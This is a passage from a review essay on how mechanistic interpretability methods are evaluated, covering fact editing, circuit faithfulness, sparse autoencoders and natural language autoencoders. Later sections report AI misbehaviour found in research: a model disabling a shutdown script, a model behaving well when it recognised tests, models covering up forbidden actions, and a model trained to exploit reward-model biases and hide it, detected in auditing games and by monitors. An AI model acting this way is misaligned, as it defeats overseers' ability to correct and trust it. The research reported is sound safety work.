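Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that word, restoring an MLP's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name.

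They then tested this idea by changing facts. They treated an MLP's weight matrix W as a lookup table that converts a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it. Their editing method, ROME, finds a value v* that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris. It then replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ such that

Ŵk* = v*

where k* is the key for the Space Needle. It chooses the Ŵ that disturbs the values for other keys least.

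The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after an edit, for the original wording and for paraphrases. The last column shows how often it still gave the correct answer the higher probability for similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle.

| Method | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
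| Ordinary retraining on the new fact | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME also worked best near the layers that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this editing performance as evidence for their explanation of where and how the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing and editing results agreed for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly. They then edited each fact at each of nine layers and measured how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If editing works best where a fact is stored, layers with larger tracing effects should give better edits.

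Hase and colleagues found that at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. They also used regression to measure how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
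| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The first figure partly reflects ROME's high average success, which was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Whether an edit was at the last layer therefore probably explains most of the variation. This left little for the tracing effect to explain. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and with different goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer explained less of the variation in these tests, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

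Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing measure different things. Causal tracing shows where the activations carry information that can restore the answer while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can make the model give a different answer. A successful edit to one layer doesn't mean that the model stored the fact there. ROME searches directly for a value that produces the new answer, so it may override a fact that the model stores in another layer.

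Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact, so they had reason to expect edits to work in several of them. But edits also worked outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues list many other studies that tested a claim about location by changing the model at that location, and warn that such tests may provide no further evidence for the claim.

### The indirect-object circuit

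In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a whole behaviour. They prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues, at the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked backwards from the output. First they patched each attention head to find the ones that affected the prediction directly, then they looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, whose main groups carry out three steps:

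1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads reduce the next group's attention to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

To test the circuit, the researchers ran the model with every attention head outside it disabled at the relevant words. Setting those heads' outputs to zero would also have removed useful information about grammar, so they used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over similar sentences. These sentences contained three different names, so the averages carried no information about which name to repeat.

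They measured performance by the logit difference. A logit is a score that the model converts into a probability, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness by the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model's logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's.

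This score is similar to the fidelity that LIME maximises. A circuit has an advantage over an ordinary surrogate because it consists of the model's own parts, but it can still reproduce the output without including everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues showed this with a smaller circuit that left out some of the heads they had found. Its gap was only 0.1, so it matched the model more closely than the full circuit did.

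They therefore added a second test, completeness. If K is any set of heads in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the model equally, so

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. When they chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads, their circuit passed. They then used an algorithm to search for the sets that would make the circuit fail. The worst gap was 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. This is the kind of test Kass recommends to his students, and it revealed a problem that the average score had hidden.

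Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the other name too should lead to more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the result is still good evidence for their explanation, because they used it to correctly predict the model's behavior on a different kind of sentence.

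The explanation is incomplete because Wang and colleagues focused on attention heads and left the MLPs intact, even though the model failed the task with no MLPs after the first layer.

### How the faithfulness score changes with the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the score of 87% depended on details that had seemed unimportant. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. They then tested the indirect-object circuit while varying three choices:

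- **What to disable:** whole attention heads, or only the connections between components.
- **What to replace it with:** an average activation, or one from a single different sentence.
- **Where to do this:** at every word, or separately for the words at which the circuit uses each head.

Depending on these choices, the score ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit favors the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as connections at specific words. When Miller and colleagues tested it that way, the median score was well over 100%.

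The score also depends on whether one averages before or after taking the ratio. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking the ratio for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. This second procedure also gave much higher scores on the real data.

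Scores also varied greatly between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while often doing much better or worse on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were already understood. At each position in a string, it calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both strings, so the connection seems unnecessary. But setting the activation to zero removes the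 information about position, which makes the connection seem essential.

Earlier researchers tested three automatic methods for finding circuits on this model and concluded that the methods made mistakes. The methods replaced activations with ones from other inputs, but the researchers graded them against the circuit needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit needed under the methods' own type of ablation, and made all three work on connections, the methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

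The choice of ablation is part of the estimand, the quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. A researcher studying how GPT-2 chooses between Mary and John should preserve the information that the next word is a name, but should remove it if the question also includes how the model comes to produce a name. Joshi and colleagues similarly interpret circuit results as the effect of a chosen ablation on the prompts tested, which doesn't establish a unique location for the behaviour. Other researchers have since studied whether several circuits can pass the same tests.

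### Models that compensate for damage

Wang and colleagues found another problem when they disabled all the name-mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads then performed the same function. The researchers called these backup name-mover heads and suspected that training with dropout had led the model to compensate in this way.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar behaviour in other language models. When they disabled one attention layer, a later layer often partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the full explanation.

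They used a simple equation to show why this matters. Suppose a network receives an input u, a component x copies it, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f represents the rest of the network. A researcher sets x to zero and sees no change in y. One possible reason is that f always equals −x, so the rest of the network cancels x and the output is zero whatever happens. Another is that f is normally zero but supplies u whenever x is missing. In that case x normally produces the whole answer, even though disabling it has no effect.

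A researcher who disables components one at a time may wrongly conclude that an important one is irrelevant, because another component can take over its function. Disabling several together can reveal the backup, as it did for Wang and colleagues, but the number of possible combinations quickly becomes too large to test.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching shows which parts of a network matter, but not what they compute. To find out what they compute, many researchers use causal abstraction. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain it as the idea that a causal model can faithfully simplify the network's full computation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a way to test whether a given causal model does so.

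Suppose a network adds three numbers. It might add the first two and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both algorithms always give the same total, so no ordinary test set can distinguish them. To test whether a certain group of neurons holds the intermediate sum, a researcher can run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 0, 7, then copy those neurons' activations from the second run into the first.

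| What the neurons hold | Calculation after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | (4 + 0) + 3 | 7 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 1 + (0 + 7) | 8 |
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The researcher repeats it on many pairs of inputs and calculates the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. This is still a prediction score, but it tests predictions about interventions, so it could detect the wrong surrogate in the bank example.

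A network may not keep its intermediate sum in a separate group of neurons. In 2023 Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the activations, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. It uses gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, to find those whose swaps best match the algorithm. Researchers were once again fitting an explanation to a training set and scoring it on held-out data, although the data now came from interventions.

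Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this search can find the wrong directions. They showed that patching a direction can produce the expected change in output by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which they call a dormant pathway.

For example, a network might turn an input x into three internal numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and calculate its output as 2h₂ + h₃. The first number is never used, the second is always zero, and the third determines the output. For an input of 3, the internal numbers are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. If a researcher then patches the direction (1, 1, 0) using a run with an input of 5, the sum of the first two numbers changes from 3 to 5 but their difference stays at 3, so they become 4 and 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the input had been 5. But the direction doesn't include the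 third number, the only one that normally determines the output.

Makelov and colleagues found real examples of this effect in the indirect-object task and in factual recall. They also argued that it could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing hadn't found them. But they did not reject the method, and they described a case where knowing the indirect-object circuit helped to find the right directions.

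In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that Makelov and colleagues had defined an illusion too broadly, because the definition also covered some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions, but agreed that the examples had helped the field.

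Both sides accept that a patch can change a network's output, but they disagree about what else a researcher must show before saying that the network itself uses the patched directions. In the three-number example, checking the activations would help, since the second number is never 1 in normal use. LIME and SHAP also rely on unnatural inputs.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) identified a more basic limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To match a network to an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. They proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the indirect-object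 task using language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

The reason is similar to the problem Hewitt and Liang found with probes. If different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input and perform the algorithm's computation. Allowing only linear maps avoids this, but that restriction is justified only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly. Causal tests therefore depend on an assumption about how networks encode information, and a high score doesn't show that the assumption is true.

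### A benchmark for causal methods

In 2025 Aaron Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe, Yonatan Belinkov (a founder of the workshop for the older community) and colleagues released *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used the common task method to test whether new methods were better than old ones. The benchmark covers four tasks, including identifying indirect objects, and five language models, and it has public leaderboards.

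The first of the benchmark's two tracks evaluates methods for finding the circuit that performs a task. It tests circuits of many sizes and gives one score for finding the parts that help the model do the task and another for finding the parts that reproduce its behaviour, including its mistakes. Earlier studies had often confused these two goals. Under the second score, a circuit that outperforms the full model loses points, which addresses one of the problems Miller and colleagues had found.

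In the second track, methods look for the place where a model represents a variable in a proposed algorithm, and interchange interventions determine the score. The main results were:

- For finding circuits, the best methods either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components to switch off.
- For finding variables, distributed alignment search did best.
- Features from sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into simpler parts without being given the variable, did no better than ordinary neurons.

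Distributed alignment search had an advantage because researchers train it on interventions like those in the test. Its win is therefore less surprising than the poor result for sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had been working on. Mueller and colleagues saw the results as evidence of real progress in the field.

*MIB* scores methods using interventions, which brings it much closer than an ordinary benchmark to the standard Olah and colleagues wanted. But they wanted researchers to test specific claims about a network, and *MIB* ranks methods by their average performance, so the top-ranked method can still give a false account of a particular model. The scores also depend on the choices of ablation and map, which Miller and Sutter showed could change the result.

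The indirect-object task has also become a benchmark outside *MIB*. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes it as one and uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score. Wang and colleagues originally chose the task partly because it had a solution people could understand. If researchers mostly study tasks like this, they will learn little about how well their methods work on behaviour that is harder to score or has no simple solution.

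Repeated use also creates a problem now that researchers are building AI agents to do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including its name-mover and S-inhibition heads, but wrongly attributes the discovery to Anthropic. An agent that appears to find this circuit may be recalling it from its training data, much as coding models recalled the solutions in SWE-bench Verified, so a fair test would require an unpublished circuit.

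## Sparse autoencoders and the turn to task performance

Many interpretability researchers spent 2023 and 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and mostly compared them by how closely they reproduced a model's activations. SAEs then did no better than ordinary neurons on *MIB*. In 2025 several teams tested whether SAEs helped with practical tasks, and the results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to change direction. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026.

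Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because many neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, are hard to interpret. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons gives each concept its own direction in the activations, with the directions overlapping. An SAE is a second network meant to recover those directions.

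### What the training objective rewards

An SAE turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, f1, f2 and so on, none of which can be negative. It then rebuilds the activation from a learned dictionary of directions, d1, d2 and so on, each of length 1:

x̂ = f1·d1 + f2·d2 + … + constant

The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

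‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f1 + f2 + …)

The first term, the reconstruction error, penalizes any difference between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second penalizes the SAE for using many features or activating them strongly. The number λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some later designs limit the number of active features directly, but they balance the same two goals.

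Neither term measures whether a feature corresponds to something the network uses. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, in perpendicular directions. Its activation for a red triangle is one unit of "red" plus one unit of "triangle". An SAE with a feature for each would reconstruct this activation perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. If it also had a "red triangle" feature, it could reconstruct the activation equally well using that feature alone, at a strength of √2, and the penalty would be only about 1.41λ. When red triangles are common and the dictionary has room for another feature, training therefore favours a "red triangle" feature, even though the network treats the two properties separately.

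### Loss recovered

A small reconstruction error can still remove something the model needs, so researchers also insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse it predicts text. A language model's loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the SAE inserted, and 12 when researchers set the layer's activations to zero. Then

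loss recovered = (12 − 3.3) / (12 − 3.0) = 97%

The figure is so high partly because zeroing the layer is an easy baseline to beat. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8, so zeroing the layer in this example raises the loss more than replacing the whole model with random guesses would. If researchers instead replaced the activations with their average, and the loss rose only to 6, the same SAE would score 90%.

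Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, proposed a more revealing measure, the compute needed to train a model that predicts as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. For the best SAEs at the time, he estimated that this was usually less than a tenth or a hundredth of the original model's training compute, even with an SAE at only one layer.

A given rise in loss is more serious for a model that was better to begin with. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study of how loss falls with compute suggests a rough formula, in which loss is 1.7 plus a term proportional to 1 / compute^0.15. Loss recovered is 97% whether loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 or from 2.0 to 2.3, but by this formula the first rise is equivalent to losing three quarters of the training compute and the second to losing 99% of it.

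Leo Gao, who had worked on SAEs at OpenAI, replied that loss recovered, when measured against a zeroed layer, "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, preferred to report the plain change in loss, and added, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality." None of these corrections would solve the red triangle problem, because both dictionaries in that example leave the model's loss unchanged.

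### Descriptions that predict when a feature is active

People also have to say what each feature means. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found a way to automate this for neurons, and other researchers later applied it to SAE features:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token.
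3. The score is based on how well the predicted activity correlates with the real activity.

Bills and colleagues did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source system that writes and scores descriptions of them, with five new scoring methods. Researchers still use such scores. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates descriptions of neurons partly by simulation, as Bills had done, and partly by detection, in which a judge predicts only whether a neuron will respond to a passage.

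These are the forward-simulation tests that Hase and Bansal ran on students, with a language model instead. They measure whether a description predicts a feature's activity, which is an association between text and activations. A feature that responds to every mention of France could get a perfect score even if no later layer used it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description can also fail on unfamiliar text.

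### Random networks and simple baselines

Heap and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores differed between trained and untrained networks. They took Pythia language models of different sizes, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, and fitted SAEs to the activations of both versions. An automated system then described the features and scored the descriptions. The scores were similar for the random and trained models, as were the usual measures of SAE quality.

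The descriptions of the random network may still have been accurate. Text is highly structured, and a random network's activations depend on which words it receives, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to a particular word. But a high average score cannot show that an SAE has found something the model learned. A saliency map has the same limitation when it looks the same for a network with random weights.

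*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features made better probes. If features correspond to concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data and be more robust to misleading data. The researchers collected 113 classification datasets and tested probes under four difficult conditions: few training examples, a rare class, some corrupted labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets. But when a procedure chose the method for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve on ordinary probes alone.

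Researchers also looked for uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beyond improving accuracy. SAE features seemed to help them find mislabelled datasets and misleading correlations, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well.

Google DeepMind's team reported a similar failure in March 2025. It trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of requests absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes did very well, and sparse probes built from SAE features did worse. The team had expected the sparse probes to perform better on new data because they were built from interpretable parts. Training the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap between the two kinds of probe.

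The comparison favours ordinary probes in one respect, because they learn directly from labels for the property being tested, while an SAE learns its features before anyone has specified that property. The results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect properties researchers can already label, but much weaker evidence about whether SAEs can reveal properties nobody thought to look for.

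### What SAEs helped researchers discover

DeepMind's team found SAE features that distinguish people and things a language model knows facts about from those it doesn't. Changing these features affected whether the model declined to answer. Many arbitrary changes to a model could have that effect, but the team had found these features without looking at whether the model declined, so a coincidence is less likely.

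Researchers at Anthropic used a related kind of dictionary to study how Claude Haiku 3.5 completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". They found that the model represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it started the second line. This is evidence of planning, even though the model produces one token at a time.

SAEs also helped in an auditing game, in which one team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and other teams tried to discover it. But in a later version with AI auditors, an SAE helped when its training data included the documents used to plant the goal, but not when it was trained only on generic data. The auditors may have been using the SAE as an indirect way to search for documents that revealed the goal.

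The poor results on detection also have exceptions. One study found that SAEs made better classifiers for personal information, but worse ones when the text was only in English.

### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

In December 2025 Nanda and seven colleagues explained their change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, but now thought this was far out of reach. They recommended choosing a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then measuring progress on a proxy task that researchers can test on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

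The researchers acknowledged their own mistakes. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* drew attention to SAEs, they learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable in general. They had designed SAEs with lower error, but did not know what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. They thought they would have learned much faster from proxy tasks.

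Their main example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the best direction by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts. SAEs did no better, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of work.

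DeepMind's team therefore advised researchers to try simple methods first, including methods that don't look inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* illustrates this with an experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They tested this causal explanation by changing the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. They did this without measuring the model's activations.

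A proxy task can also test a prediction about the model's internals. The same team had proposed that one direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. When they deleted that direction, the model stopped refusing, as predicted.

### Replies from defenders of understanding

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on the post, thought this kind of planning steered people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before inventing them. DeepMind's team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagreed about how many. But they thought the field already had too much undirected work, because researchers enjoy it. They suggested limiting exploration to about two weeks before checking whether it had led to anything testable.

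*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that two standards cannot coexist in practice. Researchers who study a model's internals do extra work that their rivals avoid, but have to match those rivals on the same task. The projects that survive are therefore those that beat the baseline, whether or not they produced any understanding. Koch and Peterson blamed benchmarks for a similar effect in machine learning. DeepMind's team partly avoids this problem by accepting successful predictions about a model as results, but most teams will find it easier to show that their method scored higher.

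Researchers can also overfit to the proxy. DeepMind's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test set and miss every lie by a model that planned more carefully. Another commenter raised a related problem with using current models as the proxy. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of the model's answer for it, but a more capable model might recognise the trick, so the method could work on current models and fail on the systems that matter. DeepMind's team advised researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal, and to change the proxy when that happens.

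Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, has not given up on full explanations and now thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he attributes many of InceptionV1's confusing neurons to flaws in the network's design and to weak interpretability tools. He reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in image networks with improved designs but the same size and training data. If he is right, the disappointing results for SAEs show that researchers were wrong to replace neurons with SAE features, but are little evidence about whether networks can be understood.

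### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had previously focused on explaining models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact.

Part of the reason is that developers can learn less from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms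 has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text has proved tractable. Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

### How activation-to-text tools work

Earlier tools of this kind needed labelled examples. *LatentQA*, for instance, trained a language model to answer questions about activations, using answers that researchers had generated for the purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for labels. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs of text, z. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

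‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. This is the first term of the SAE objective, with English in place of a list of feature strengths. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always gives the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective does not require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their reconstruction scores improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on summaries of the text that produced each activation, and penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

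### How researchers check the translations

Since a good reconstruction is not enough, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in several other ways. They began with five tasks where they could work out what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though on one classification task they rose only from 83% to 86%. Of the three NLAs they trained, the one for Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest reconstruction scores but did best on four of the five tasks, so the two measures can rank NLAs for different models differently. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tests cannot show that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

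*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses that gap with questions that a model can't or won't answer directly. One test uses English essays by writers from nine native-language groups and checks whether NLA explanations reveal each writer's native language. As a control, the researchers ask the model itself, using 32 different wordings.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested causation by repeating the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, whose explanations mentioned a plan to end with "rabbit". They edited the explanations to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. At a sufficient strength, this worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house".

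In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions also revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. This made the model give odd numbers much more often than adding a random direction did. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment because the edit did not contain the answer it produced.

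Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks whether signs of that belief in the explanations change in the expected direction. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards evaluation awareness, and tended to become less common when they made test prompts more realistic. They appeared on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers warn against reading these figures as the model's degree of belief, because they counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens gave a sign.

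They returned to the auditing game for a test with a known answer. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover why the model behaved this way. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, and SAEs did not help.

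The test is impressive because a plausible but wrong explanation would fail it. However, the researchers extended an earlier grading rule so that auditors could pass with evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rule had undervalued. They checked the new rule against 22 reports they had graded by hand. An auditor without an NLA also did well when it could search the documents used in the first stage of training.

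### True, false and merely identifying

NLA explanations often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average.

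A reconstructor may need only enough information to identify an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a natural language autoencoder that Chalnev developed independently. Its explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item from 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and an arbitrary serial number could provide that much.

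The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a shared code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth, and the two models consistently came to rely on false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating explanations into French, which hardly affected the reconstruction. That rules out codes that depend on the exact choice or order of words. But a false statement keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so their test could miss the kind of code found in the artificial setting.

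Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continued, explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false statements in their own models. Chen proposes scoring an explanation by the whole range of activations compatible with it, because a reconstructor that outputs a single activation cannot distinguish between two explanations that imply different ranges with the same average. This scoring method reduced the growth in unsupported details without making the explanations less useful.

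Some evidence from outside Anthropic is more favourable. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and translated the difference into text, which revealed the word for most of the models.

Anthropic's researchers apply a similar standard to a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which lists concepts a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the lens and tested it partly by intervening on the representations it found. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, judged an improved version by how reliably it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. For example,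 a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas should represent Texas before it answers Austin.

### Whether this is a return to prediction

Researchers were already judging SAEs by scores before the turn to task performance, so SAEs fit awkwardly into a story in which interpretability researchers finally adopted machine learning's standards. Reconstruction error, loss recovered and description scores all measure how well one thing predicts another. DeepMind's team abandoned those scores because it could not tell how they related to understanding or safety. Ngo suggested a longer version of the story, in which early AI researchers tried to understand cognition and deep learning researchers put that aim on hold in favour of measures that were easier to read. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

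Some of the replacements, such as detecting harmful requests, are ordinary prediction tests of the kind Breiman favored. Other tasks are harder to pass with a false explanation, such as finding a goal planted in a model or predicting what a model will do after an edit to its activations. These tests come closer to the standard Olah and colleagues wanted, although they still measure correct predictions more directly than correct accounts of the mechanism.

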